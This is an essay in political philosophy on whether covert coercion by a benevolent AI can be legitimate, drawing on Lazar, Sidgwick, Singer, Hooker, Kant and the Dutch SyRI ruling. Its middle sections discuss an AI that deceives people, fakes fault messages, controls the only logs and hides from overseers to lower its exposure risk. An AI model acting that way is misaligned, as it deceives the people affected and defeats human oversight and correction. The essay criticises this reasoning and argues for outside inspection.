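# Can secret coercion by benevolent AI be morally legitimate?

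## What covert coercion is, and what makes power legitimate

Covert coercion is the use of force, threats or blocked options to control what people do while hiding that control from them. Secret police and intelligence services have long practised it, and novelists have imagined machines doing so for humanity's good. AI makes it more practical, because software that predicts what people will do can also run the ticket gates, payment systems and accounts they depend on. Political philosophers ask what entitles someone to hold power over others, and that question is harder to answer when the people subject to the power do not know it exists.

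Suppose a city uses an AI system to forecast violent crime. The system predicts that a man will take a train across town and assault someone, so it cancels his ticket. When the station gate rejects him, he assumes it is a fault and goes home, and the assault never happens. Nobody tells him or the person he might have attacked what the system did.

### Whether a cancelled ticket is coercion

The usual definition of coercion does not quite fit covert coercion by an AI. *Coercion*, Kiener's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. A guard who locks a cell door uses force on the prisoner's body, which keeps him there whatever he wants. A robber who demands money at gunpoint uses a threat to influence the victim's will. The victim still chooses whether to hand over the wallet, but the robber has made refusing too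 dangerous. On almost every account, the pressure must come from a person or group, so a snowstorm that stops the trains coerces nobody.

Much of the philosophical work on coercion since Robert Nozick's 1969 article has dealt with threats, which have to reach their target. Even an anonymous blackmailer has to tell the victim what he demands, so coercion that the victim knows nothing about has to work by force or by taking options away. Nozick himself would probably not have called the cancelled ticket coercion. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on his article, describes someone who does not know that he will be captured and punished if he robs a bank. That person is unfree to rob the bank, but nobody has coerced him.

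Other writers define coercion more broadly. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, observes that most accounts since Nozick identify coercion with pressure on the will. On his own view, as Kiener summarises it, one person coerces another by using a significant difference in power to constrain or alter what the other can do. The cancelled ticket easily fits that description. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, uses the term more narrowly. He distinguishes coercion, which works through directives and penalties, from "pre-emptive governance", which determines what is possible. He imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city whose software makes every forbidden act impossible. An inhabitant who tries to hit a neighbour finds that he can't. The city needs no threats or laws because nobody can disobey, but we can still ask what gives its designers the right to decide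 which acts to make impossible.

If that is right, the narrow sense of coercion leaves out too much, because a government could escape the charge just by replacing its police officers with locks. The wider sense is more useful for discussing hidden power. In that sense, coercion is making someone act, or stopping them, by force, by threat or by removing their options.

A threat proposes to make a person worse off and an offer proposes to make them better off, so telling the two apart requires a point of comparison, which Nozick called the baseline. He described a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does as he asks. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings and no slavery. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and since the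 slave prefers the moral one, the proposal is a threat. Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events at all. A companion handout, also titled *Coercion* (2026), gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer.

Whether the city made the man worse off by refusing his ticket depends on which baseline is used. A paid ticket normally opens the gate, so by that measure he is worse off. By the moral measure, it depends on what he was going to do. Nobody is entitled to a ride to an assault, but he had paid for the journey and had not yet done anything wrong. If the forecast was mistaken, he may have been on his way to spend the evening with his sister.

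Some philosophers define coercion so that only a wrongful threat counts. On that definition, "legitimate coercion" is close to a contradiction, and an argument about whether a benevolent AI may coerce people would become an argument about vocabulary. On the views Kiener calls non-moralised, a robber's threat to shoot and a police officer's order to drop the gun are both coercion, and which of them is justified is a separate question.

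Coercion also differs from persuasion and manipulation. Persuasion gives someone reasons and leaves them to judge. Manipulation bypasses their judgement, for instance by lying or exploiting a fear, but leaves their options unchanged. If the city had kept the man's ticket valid and sent him a false message that the line was closed, it would have manipulated him, but he could still have caught the train. Instead, the city coerced him by cancelling the ticket, which removed that option, and also deceived him by pretending the cancellation was a fault.

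Influence can be hidden without being coercive, as a recent experiment on Reddit shows. Researchers ran AI accounts on a forum where people invite arguments against their own views, as part of a project on using AI to reduce political polarization, a University of Zurich spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025). The Decoder counted 1,783 comments over roughly four months, 137 of which the original posters credited with changing or seriously challenging their opinion. Some were written under invented identities, such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The researchers did not disclose that a machine wrote the comments because, they said in a note included in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The forum's moderators called this manipulation and the lead researcher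 received a formal warning, but it was not coercion, since every reader remained free to ignore the comments, argue back or leave.

### Covert, deniable and opaque

An act is covert when someone deliberately hides the act, its author or its reason from the people it affects. It is deniable when whoever ordered it can plausibly disclaim it if it comes to light. The best-known examples of deniable acts are states' covert operations. If a police unit secretly cancels tickets but keeps a full signed record in a locked cabinet, the cancellations are covert but not deniable. Suppose instead that a mayor tells a contractor to "keep the weekend quiet" and asks for no written reports, and the contractor cancels the tickets. These cancellations are deniable because the mayor can blame the contractor if a journalist finds out.

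A system is opaque when it is hard to understand, whether or not anyone is hiding anything. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, uses the word more broadly and names three sources of opacity: secrecy, complexity, and the inscrutability of models whose workings even specialists cannot follow. His example, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has all three. The company would not say what data it had trained the model on or how large the model was. It did publish a technical paper of about 100 pages and a 60-page account of risks, which Lazar thinks gave valuable details of how the company had built the system and also showed how complex the whole system is. It seems better to treat secrecy separately, because it has a different remedy. A city can end secrecy by opening its files, but if the forecast comes from a model that nobody can interpret, the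 man still won't learn why the system picked him.

Coercion can also be more or less covert. In the ticket case the city hides the act itself, so the man does not know that anyone did anything. If the gate had shown the words "cancelled by order", he would have known of the act but not its author. If it had also named the city's safety office, he would have known the author but not the reason. The city could give each man a reason and still keep secret the rule behind it, for example that the system cancels travel whenever it estimates the chance of violence at above 80 per cent. It could also hide the system's existence, and then no resident, lawyer or councillor would know what to ask about.

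Each can occur without the other. A city could debate and publish its rule while concealing every cancellation, or it could notify each passenger and conceal the rule. It also matters whom the city hides things from. A judge or an auditor who sees the list of cancelled tickets can object on the man's behalf, but nobody can do so if the whole system is secret.

### What for, how, and by whom

A benign end is an aim that would benefit the people coerced or others, rather than the power-holder. Preventing an assault qualifies, since it spares the victim an injury and perhaps spares the would-be attacker a prison sentence. Motives can be mixed, since a mayor who is up for re-election also gains from a weekend without violence. The more she hides, the harder it is for anyone else to tell whether her end is benign or she only claims it is.

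Lazar thinks power needs more than a benign end to be legitimate. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. He considers it suspect even in good hands because it exposes people to the risk of wrongful interference, sets some above others, and takes decisions about a shared life away from the people who share it. He therefore asks what people who hold power use it for, how they use it, and what right they have to use it.

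Substantive justification, in Lazar's terms, concerns what power is used for. The power must serve good enough ends and do more good than harm. Procedural legitimacy concerns how power is used. Those in power must go no further than their purpose needs, and they must follow clear rules that people know in advance and apply them alike to like cases. Someone who faces an adverse decision must be able to see the evidence and answer it, and the governed must be able to challenge the people in charge and ultimately replace them. Proper authority concerns who uses power. For governing power, Lazar traces this authority to democratic authorisation by the governed, and he argues that they must also be able to find out whether the other conditions hold.

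A good result bears only on whether power is used for good ends. In his lecture, Lazar imagines a ruler, A, who has power over B, C and D and uses it well. If no rule obliges A to keep doing so, the others remain exposed to whatever A decides next, which republican political theorists call domination. And if A alone decides what counts as a good end, while the others disagree and cannot hold A to account, they are not A's equals and do not govern themselves, however well things turn out. On this view, people have a reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator simply because he is a dictator.

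Good procedure does not supply authority either. Lazar's example is the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the platform's decisions about what users may post. He thinks its rulings are often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but he denies that it has authority to govern anyone, because Facebook decided on its own to create it.

Lazar still accepts that a sufficiently valuable end can outweigh the objections to unaccountable power, and he mentions emergency powers in the face of a grave and urgent threat. This exception applies only where less objectionable means would not achieve something comparably valuable, and even then the objections leave what he calls a moral residue. But a defender of secret coercion could appeal to it, because secrecy may sometimes be the only thing that works.

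Some philosophers reject the separation of the three questions. Lazar cites Richard Arneson for the view that competence alone gives someone the right to exercise power, so if power is used wisely, no one has grounds to complain about who holds it. A related argument from medicine is that most people would choose a treatment that works better for reasons nobody understands over one that comes with a full explanation. Lazar replies that medicine differs from most uses of power because researchers can measure in trials how well a treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. By contrast, when a judge keeps a defendant in jail because software rates him likely to be rearrested, no one can check afterwards what he would have done if released.

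### The ticket under the three questions

That reply bears on the cancelled ticket. There was no assault, as the city wanted, but there would also have been none if the forecast had been wrong. To learn how often the system is right in live use, the city would have to leave some flagged tickets valid and count the assaults that followed. Testing the system on old records first would provide some evidence, but it wouldn't establish what this man would have done tonight. So even the question of ends, where the city's case looks strongest, is hard to answer.

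If the forecast was right, the city prevented a serious injury by making one man miss a journey, and it is hard to dispute that this did more good than harm. But that doesn't show that the city needed to act secretly. It could have sent an officer to the platform, warned the intended victim, or telephoned the man. A defender of the city could object to each alternative. A man who knows that the city has blocked his train may simply drive, and a warning may frighten someone who can do little about it. An officer who tells a passenger that a computer expects him to attack somebody humiliates a person who has so far done nothing, whereas a broken ticket leaves him with his reputation and no police record. How good these objections are depends on facts about the man and the alternatives, and in a secret programme only the city can judge those facts.

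As for how the power is used, the intervention is at least small. It stopped one journey on one evening, and it is hard to think of a lighter way to keep someone off a train. But the traveller cannot contest a decision he mistakes for a mechanical fault, and he could not have known the rule in advance. People outside the programme also cannot see whether the system treats like cases alike, or whether it cancels more tickets in poor districts than in rich ones at the same predicted risk.

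It is least clear who is exercising the power, because the example does not say who set the system up. A city council may have voted for it, or a police chief may have bought it out of an existing budget. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that automated decisions often create new power relations that need their own justification, even where the older institution already had one. They point to COMPAS, software that rates defendants before trial, which gave a private company influence over detention that had belonged to the state. By the same reasoning, the right of the police to arrest a violent man does not automatically give a software supplier the right to decide who may travel. Stone and Mittelstadt also warn against inferring legitimacy from public approval, since the public thought well of Volkswagen and Enron until their misconduct came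 out. If residents are pleased with the falling crime figures, that does not mean they have approved the cancellations that may have produced them.

The officials may never have seen the man's name. Lazar argues that an AI system itself exercises power when it materially affects people through decisions that its designers and operators can neither foresee nor control. If the city's system works like that, a vote to install it authorised the officials who run it, but may not have covered a choice that none of them made.

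## Government House: a utilitarian elite that keeps its principles secret

Suppose the officials behind the ticket system know exactly what it does and have thought hard about whether to tell anyone. They might reason that cancelling a ticket is right only as long as nobody finds out. If passengers knew that the city could cancel any journey because of a forecast, many would stop trusting the railway, and anyone planning an assault would drive instead. The cancellation would then do more harm than good. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher at Cambridge, wrote the classic statement of this reasoning.

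### Sidgwick's argument

Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts only by their results. It holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Utilitarians normally want people to tell the truth, keep their promises and obey the law, so that people can rely on one another. But following any such rule will sometimes produce less happiness than making an exception. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick asked what a utilitarian should do about these exceptions, including those that suit only people of exceptional intellect or character. In a community of enlightened utilitarians, everyone could know about the exceptions without harm, but in a real community, announcing them might weaken rules that people need.

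Sidgwick inferred that whether an act is right can depend on who knows about it. In a passage that Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reprints, he says it may be right to do something and recommend it privately when it would be wrong to advocate it openly, and to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. Some acts may be right in comparative secrecy that would be wrong "in the face of the world". If the agent can expect perfect secrecy, an act may be right even when it would be wrong to recommend it to a single friend.

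Sidgwick admitted that most people think secrecy can't make a bad act good, and he thought there were strong utilitarian reasons for them to go on thinking so. He therefore concluded that his own opinion, that secrecy sometimes can, "should itself be kept comparatively secret". Philosophers call his position esoteric morality, the view that some acts are right only if they, or the principles behind them, stay secret.

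Second-order publicity is a less secretive arrangement, in which a city openly debates its rule and hides only the individual cancellations. Sidgwick's conclusion counts against it, because an open debate about when officials may secretly break the rules could weaken those rules. His proposal also requires more secrecy than rules of thumb do. A hospital that tells its doctors to follow a checklist instead of their own calculations can explain why to any doctor who asks, whereas Sidgwick thought it better that some people not learn the reasons.

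He seems to have followed his own advice in a mild way. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) says that he resigned his Cambridge fellowship in 1869 because he could no longer honestly subscribe to the Church of England's articles of faith. The next year he published a pamphlet urging preachers to be as sincere and exact as scientists. He then stopped openly attacking organised religion, apparently because he had decided that further attacks would not add to the general happiness.

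### The governor's residence

Bernard Williams, one of utilitarianism's best-known critics, called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the usual name for a British colonial governor's residence. Peter Singer, a utilitarian who defends Sidgwick, explained the image in an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, which the economist Bryan Caplan reprinted. In his description, officials in a white Victorian building make simple rules for people they regard as simple, and bring them up to believe that the rules are always right. The officials themselves break the rules whenever they think this serves the general good, but they keep it secret because the others might stop obeying if they knew.

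The Government House image suits Sidgwick's period and to some extent Sidgwick himself, who served on the Indian Civil Service Board. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was unable to rise above the imperialist and racist tendencies of his time. These facts don't refute his argument. Singer agrees that it is objectionable to assume that one nation is wise enough to rule others, but he denies that esoteric morality depends on it. Someone might rightly break a rule in secret without belonging to a ruling class.

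This seems right about private life but is less convincing about government, where secrecy can also hide who belongs to the elite and who chose them. People under a secret programme do not know they have a governor, so they cannot resent or petition one as colonial subjects could.

### Four secrets

In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick at length and argue that consequentialists have to accept esoteric morality. They defend five claims: some acts are right only if virtually nobody learns of them; some people know better than others what is right; different groups may therefore need different moral instructions; a consequentialist may have to discourage other people from accepting consequentialism; and philosophers who believe all this should perhaps not say so openly.

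They give an example for each step of Sidgwick's passage, starting with charity. A consequentialist may believe that well-off people should give away everything they can spare. But a public appeal for that much could make people cynical about ethics, while an appeal for 10 per cent of income might raise more money. So it may be right to ask for 10 per cent in public and to ask privately for more from the few who would give it. In the interview that Caplan reprinted, Singer accepted that this would be esoteric morality. He added that he would give the full reasoning to anyone who asked why the figure was not 20 per cent, which makes the secret fairly harmless.

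In the second example, an officer in a counter-terrorism unit trains a chosen few to break prisoners psychologically and orders everyone else to treat prisoners humanely, because the others would use such methods too often. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say they need not settle the empirical question of whether anyone can use torture only in the rare cases that justify it. For their purpose it is enough that the answer might be yes, but a government that wanted to set up such a unit would have to answer the question.

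The third case is about mercy. A soldier with two small children has deserted, and the fixed penalty is life imprisonment. Only one or two trusted people know. The general posts him behind the lines, orders him to say nothing and has the records destroyed. If other soldiers learned that fathers could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well, but secrecy avoids that harm and lets the children keep their father. The case is sympathetic, but another father already serving life for the same offence would have a strong complaint, which he can't make because the general has destroyed the evidence.

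In the last example, which is the hardest to accept, a surgeon is about to operate on the brain of a patient whose heart, liver and kidneys would save four other people. Nobody would suspect anything if the patient died on the table. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that, if secrecy were perfect, it would be right for her to kill him. They add that real surgeons never have such certainty, that killing patients would destroy the trust on which medicine depends, and that it is probably better to tell doctors, even in private, never to consider it.

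The examples that are easiest to accept are the least relevant to secret coercion. The charity appeal leaves everyone free to give what they like, and the general lets a man off. Only the torturers and the surgeon use force on someone, and in those cases the defence relies on facts that are left open or stipulated.

### Public rules and blame

Brad Hooker is also a consequentialist, but instead of judging each act by its results, he considers an act wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would produce the best results. In *Publicity in morality* (2010), his reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, he holds that such rules must be fit for everyone to know, to teach to children and to cite when justifying their conduct to others. So he rejects any rule that works only while most people don't know about it.

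Hooker allows people to break the rules to prevent a disaster, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that this exception can still require secrecy. They imagine a country of one genius and a million people who can follow only very simple rules. The country can defend itself only if every soldier obeys the rule never to leave his post without orders. One day the genius sees that resistance is hopeless, runs away and meets a television crew. If he explains that the rule has an exception for disasters, every frightened soldier will start to believe he is facing one. To prevent a disaster, the genius may have to lie, and so practise esoteric morality.

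The example does show that Hooker cannot rule out secrecy completely. De Lazari-Radek and Singer go further and say that the two theories hardly differ in practice, since Hooker is willing to count even one person's death as a disaster. That seems to overstate the similarity. Secretly cancelling a ticket to prevent a punch might produce a small net gain, which is enough for Sidgwick's argument but not for Hooker's exception, because a punch isn't a disaster.

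Hooker's better argument, in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (2016), is about blame. He notes that his opponents accept that when a secret breach of a good rule comes to light, the public should sometimes react with hostility even if the breach was right, because otherwise people will think the rule no longer holds. They also accept that it is hard to see what good it would do to blame someone for following the best public rules. On their view, people may be rightly blamed for an act even if they deserve no criticism for it. Hooker objects that blame normally responds to what someone did, not to the good that blaming them would do. He argues that if public rules settle whom we should blame, they should also settle what is wrong.

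If a journalist discovered the cancelled tickets, then on Sidgwick's reasoning the public perhaps ought to condemn the city, even if every cancellation was right, to discourage imitators. The officials could then accept the condemnation as useful without treating it as evidence that they had done wrong.

Hooker, who was not writing about machines, does concede that holding everyone to the same rules is less compelling when one agent is far more intelligent than the rest. He says that theories like his have not tried to answer what morality requires of such an agent. A superintelligent AI would be in that position. But the story of the genius also stipulates that he judges the battle correctly and has no plan of his own to lose the war. People would have to check both in an AI, and they can't do that if they don't know its programme exists.

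### What a consequentialist can absorb

Consequentialists can accept many of these objections, because deceit, condescension and rule by an elite usually do harm, and they can weigh that harm with the other results. De Lazari-Radek and Singer give five reasons for openness in most cases: a shared moral code helps people trust one another, open discussion exposes mistakes, elites easily convince themselves that they deserve their privileges, schools have to teach morality in public, and most people would prefer that politicians and doctors not deceive them about the principles they follow.

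They develop the point about discussion using Williams's own scene. Colonial administrators sit in cane chairs and debate how best to govern, consulting one another and the imperial government but never the people they rule. The administrators soon believe that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone. Williams's complaint then becomes a warning that governing this way leads to bad decisions, which a consequentialist has good reason to take seriously.

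How much harm a hidden deception does depends on the kind of utilitarianism. Goodin (2010), in *Government house utilitarianism*, makes the general point that a criticism may be devastating to one variety and not apply to another. Sidgwick thought that only states of consciousness have ultimate value, so for him a deception that nobody ever discovers or feels does no harm in itself. Other utilitarians count whether people get what they want, even if they never find out. If someone wants honest opinions of her work and her friends flatter her, her life goes worse in that respect. By the same reasoning, the man at the ticket gate loses something if he would have wanted to know the truth, even if he enjoys his evening at home.

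Some philosophers, including John Rawls and Bernard Gert, would stop the argument earlier by making publicity part of the definition of morality, an idea with roots in Kant. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that whether an act can be right only if done in secret is a real moral question, which a definition can't answer. They do accept that anyone who acts in secret must be willing for others to do the same, also in secret, in similar circumstances. Their reply is good, but it addresses only whether an act is right, not whether the officials had any authority to do it.

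Another objection is harder for consequentialists to dismiss because it uses their own standard. An elite that hides its policy cuts itself off from evidence it needs to know whether the policy does good. Any moral theory imposes burdens, and whether they are worth it depends partly on how heavy they are. The people who bear them usually know this best. They can be wrong or selfish, as Dickens's Scrooge is about what morality asks of him, but nobody can sensibly weigh the burdens without hearing from them.

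The elite could answer that it can survey people about burdens without revealing its principles. Critics of esoteric theories reply that whether a burden is acceptable depends partly on the reasons for it, so people who have a say about the burdens should also have a say about the theory. That inference is doubtful, because someone can be an authority on his own losses without being one on moral theory. But the objection to secret coercion rests mainly on the narrower claim that people should have a say about their own burdens. The city can ask travellers in general how much they mind missing a train, but it can't ask this man what he missed tonight, because he doesn't know that anyone made him miss it.

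### The cost of exposure

A consequentialist who wants to act in secret has to allow for the chance that the secret comes out. The simple calculation below illustrates how, using invented numbers and assuming that a single scale can measure all the good and harm.

Suppose each secret act does good *b* and has a chance *q* of being exposed. Exposure does harm *D*, for example by destroying trust, and ends the programme. Otherwise the programme stops after *n* acts.

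The first act always happens. The second happens only if the first stays secret, which has probability 1 − *q*. The third has probability (1 − *q*)², and so on. Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of acts, (1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*)/*q*, and each act does *b* of good. The chance of exposure at some point is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, and exposure costs *D*. The expected net value of the programme is therefore:

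(1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*) × (*b*/*q* − *D*)

The first bracket is positive if there is any risk of exposure, so the programme has a net benefit only if *b* is greater than *qD*. The table shows results for *b* = 1 and at most 50 acts.

| Chance of exposure per act (*q*) | Harm from exposure (*D*) | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60 | −6.4 |
| 0.02 | 40 | +6.4 |
| 0.01 | 60 | +15.8 |
| 0.001 | 60 | +45.9 |

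The same test applies to a single act. The surgeon who kills one patient to save four saves a net three lives. If the chance of exposure is one in a hundred, the killing fails the test if the scandal would lead to more than 300 deaths, for instance because people become afraid of hospitals. This may be part of why de Lazari-Radek and Singer would tell real doctors never to consider it.

The number of acts changes the size of the result but not whether it is positive. With *D* = 40, a programme of 200 acts has about a 98 per cent chance of exposure, yet the result is still positive because *D* stays the same however long the deception lasts. Realistically, people would be angrier about a longer deception. If *D* is 40 plus 0.5 for every act so far, the twentieth act has an expected net benefit of zero, and every later act does more harm than good on average.

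The actor therefore has to estimate *q* and *D* itself. Suppose the true values are those in the first row, but the actor believes that the chance of exposure is 1 per cent instead of 2. It then expects a gain of 15.8 when the correct figure is a loss of 6.4. Outsiders might catch the mistake, but they don't know there is anything to check. Past cases are of only limited help. When Walker asked Singer for a noble lie that had worked, Singer couldn't think of one offhand, though he was sure that some existed. Walker had already suggested that the successful ones stay hidden. The record of states' covert operations has the same problem, since the known cases are the ones that came out.

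The other, stranger consequence is that an actor that is better at hiding has a stronger case for hiding, because a smaller *q* makes the programme look better. At *q* = 0.02, an act has a net expected benefit only if exposure would do less than 50 units of harm, but at *q* = 0.001 the limit is 1,000. An AI system that ran the ticket gates, wrote the fault messages and kept the only logs might make *q* very low.

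### Whether skill at hiding is a reason to hide

A defender of secret machine coercion could accept this result. If the damage comes from exposure, an actor that is less likely to be exposed is less likely to do damage. We also let skilled surgeons attempt operations that we would forbid to clumsy ones. And sometimes coercion clearly works only because it is secret. Suppose an AI system detects that someone is ordering the last component of a bomb. It marks the item as out of stock while the police investigate. If the shop announced the block, the buyer would go elsewhere, perhaps before anyone could find him. It is hard to say that he is entitled to an immediate explanation.

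This is a strong case for hiding the act but a weaker one for hiding the rule. A legislature could openly pass a law that lets shops delay dangerous orders without telling the buyer, and the delays would work about as well as under a secret law. Sidgwick's further step of keeping the rule secret would be needed only if a public law revealed too much.

The comparison with the surgeon also fails because skill at hiding, unlike surgical skill, does not make an act more likely to do good, and it makes a harmful act harder to stop. If a programme is doing harm and only exposure can end it, it will carry out 50 acts on average at *q* = 0.02 and 1,000 at *q* = 0.001. The formula includes exposure only as a loss because *b* is assumed to be positive. If the actor is wrong about that, exposure protects everyone else by ending the programme.

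Losing this kind of correction can outweigh the advantages of secrecy. Suppose a programme of 50 acts has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, in which case each act does 1 unit of good, and a 20 per cent chance that its designers have misunderstood something, in which case each act does 3 units of harm. If we ignore the harm done if the secret gets out, a programme that nobody can stop has an expected value of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 150 = 10. If outsiders can spot a harmful programme and end it after ten acts, the expected value is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 30 = 34. Even if openness halved the good that a sound programme did, the open programme's expected value would be 14, still higher than the secret one's. An independent inspector sworn to secrecy could achieve the same result if he noticed the harm as quickly and had the power to end the programme. So this argument requires that someone outside the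 programme can see it and stop it, but not that everyone is told.

This reasoning therefore seems to be a poor guide for machines, because it gives the most freedom to whichever system people are least able to check, and being hard to check is no evidence of good aims or judgement. A consequentialist can agree, and can support a strict public ban on secret machine coercion because systems that applied this reasoning to themselves would make too many mistakes. But under Sidgwick's argument, a system that was sure of its calculation and its secrecy should still break the ban. People who live alongside such systems so have reason to make hiding difficult, whatever the systems calculate.

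The formula leaves out other harms as well. People may discover a hidden act ten years later, after the programme has ended. Keeping it hidden takes further deceptions, so the city that blamed a faulty gate may need a false maintenance record and a technician willing to sign it. The formula also leaves out any loss to people who never learn they were deceived.

Suspicion can do damage even when there is no secret. After a debate in which Singer recommended giving roughly 10 per cent of income, Caplan concluded in *Singer and the Noble Lie* that Singer was almost certainly hiding a more extreme view for the greater good, and cited the 2010 paper as evidence. This may be unfair to Singer, who has said that people on high incomes should give considerably more than that. But anyone known to accept esoteric morality is open to the same suspicion, and denying it doesn't help, because people would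 expect a denial whether or not there was a secret. If passengers learned that the city's AI was willing to deceive them for their own good, they would have reason to wonder whether each broken ticket gate was really broken.

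## Secret risk scoring and face recognition: The Hague and New Orleans

Immanuel Kant drew almost the opposite conclusion from Sidgwick's about plans that work only in secret. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he proposed a test for actions that affect other people's rights. The principle behind such an action is unjust if openly admitting it would make everyone resist and so defeat the action's purpose. One of his examples is a large state that intends to absorb a smaller neighbour whenever this suits it. Announcing this would ruin the plan, because the small states would unite against the large one.

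Kant thought that any plan that fails the test is unjust, but that a plan can pass it and still be unjust. A ruler with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan because nobody can stop him.

The test is hard to apply because the same conduct can fall under several principles. Suppose a railway sends ticket inspectors in plain clothes. If an inspector's principle is "I will board the third carriage at 8.15", announcing it would defeat its purpose, and the test would forbid every surprise inspection. If the principle is "inspectors sometimes travel in plain clothes", the railway can print it on the tickets. The second description seems more relevant to passengers' rights, but then the result depends largely on who picks the description. The test also seems to condemn some good plans, since a family that hides a refugee from a murderous regime can't announce its plan either. A defender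 of Kant could say that only resistance by people with a just complaint counts, but then we have to know what is just before we can apply the test.

John Rawls applied publicity to the principles of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing what position they will have in it. They must assume that everyone will know the principles they choose. This rules out Sidgwick's arrangement, because nobody can choose a principle that works only if most people are ignorant of it. But Rawls was concerned with the principles behind a society's main institutions, and a state could publish all of those while hiding which bank accounts its inspectors look at. In 2020, a Dutch court ruled on a roughly similar secret.

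### How SyRI worked

The Dutch government used SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (system risk indication), to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law by combining files from different agencies. SyRI grew out of earlier projects, including one that began in 2005, in which officials in 65 municipalities compared welfare recipients' living arrangements with their water use. SyRI had a basis in statute from January 2014, and the government launched five projects under it, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020).

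A project began when several agencies, such as a city government and the tax office, asked the minister of social affairs to run SyRI for them. The law listed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, pensions, debts and benefits, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data outside the list. A separate foundation replaced names and addresses with codes and checked the files against a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, more for rarer ones, and anyone whose score reached a cut-off became a potential hit. The foundation then restored these people's names and sent their data to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate, who tried to remove false alarms and decided whom to report as worth investigating.

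A risk report could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it. No agency could penalise anyone based on a report alone, so SyRI was mostly surveillance, and any coercion came from others. The court still thought a report significantly affected the private life of the person it named.

The government was open about SyRI's existence. It had to announce each project in the official gazette, and in one Rotterdam project residents received a letter. But no law obliged anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that there was a risk report about them, though they could check the register if they asked. The government kept the risk model, its warning signs and the data used in each project secret, apart from a few examples, such as a bank balance that rises sharply within a year, or several lock-up garages and a sudden collection of vehicles.

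AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens* quotes the ministry's reason for the secrecy, which was that disclosing what the inspectors were looking for would let potential lawbreakers know exactly which stored data to concentrate on.

### Whether SyRI found any fraud

It is hard to tell how well SyRI worked. AlgorithmWatch obtained results for only one project, in Capelle aan den IJssel, which produced 113 risk reports. According to Privacy-Web, AlgorithmWatch said 62 of these were false positives. Tamara van Ark, the state secretary responsible, denied this but gave no figures. The newspaper de Volkskrant found that SyRI had not detected a single case of fraud, though DutchNews.nl (2019) described the newspaper's finding more cautiously, saying it was unclear whether SyRI had detected any. Rotterdam's mayor stopped a project in his city because he thought it went too far.

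If 62 of the 113 reports were wrong, the error rate was about 55 per cent, though inspectors who picked households at random would probably do worse. To defend the system, the ministry would have needed to show what resulted from the other 51 reports.

Parliament had trouble finding this out. According to answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, the ministry had an evaluation of SyRI in March 2018 but did not release it until June 2019. The ministry denied hiding disappointing results. In Buitenweg and Van Ark's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2018), a written exchange between a Green member of parliament and the state secretary, Van Ark admitted that the foundation had destroyed files from two projects almost a year and a half after the legal four-week deadline. In January 2020, Buitenweg was still asking about the Capelle project, and whether ministers were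 free to do their best to avoid parliament's questions, in another set of *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2020).

### What the court objected to

A group of civil-society organisations sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets a state interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society.

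The court accepted much of the government's case. It agreed that fraud undermines the solidarity that social security depends on, and that the state should use new technology to fight fraud. The government estimated social security fraud at 153 million euros and welfare fraud at between 500 million and 1 billion euros, and the claimants did not dispute these figures. The judges also held that the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI would be effective.

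The government lost because nobody could check its claims about SyRI. It told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts and did not learn for itself. The court said it couldn't assess this because the state had disclosed neither the model nor any other information that would let the judges verify it. For the same reason, people named in a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it, and people the model had not flagged couldn't find out whether the state had good grounds to process their data.

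The judges also worried about discrimination, because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. They saw a risk that the model would pick people out because they were poor or had an immigrant background. The court found that nobody could tell from the legislation whether the safeguards against this were good enough, but it did not find that such discrimination had happened.

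There was also no independent check on each project. Each agency decided for itself whether its data were necessary, and no outsider reviewed the combined data beforehand. The steering group that advised the minister was made up of bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and he could ignore its advice.

The court objected that the law gave no insight into the model and had no "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". It didn't demand that the state publish everything, and its wording could allow a secret model under strong independent inspection. The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect but left in place the more general law on sharing data between agencies. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

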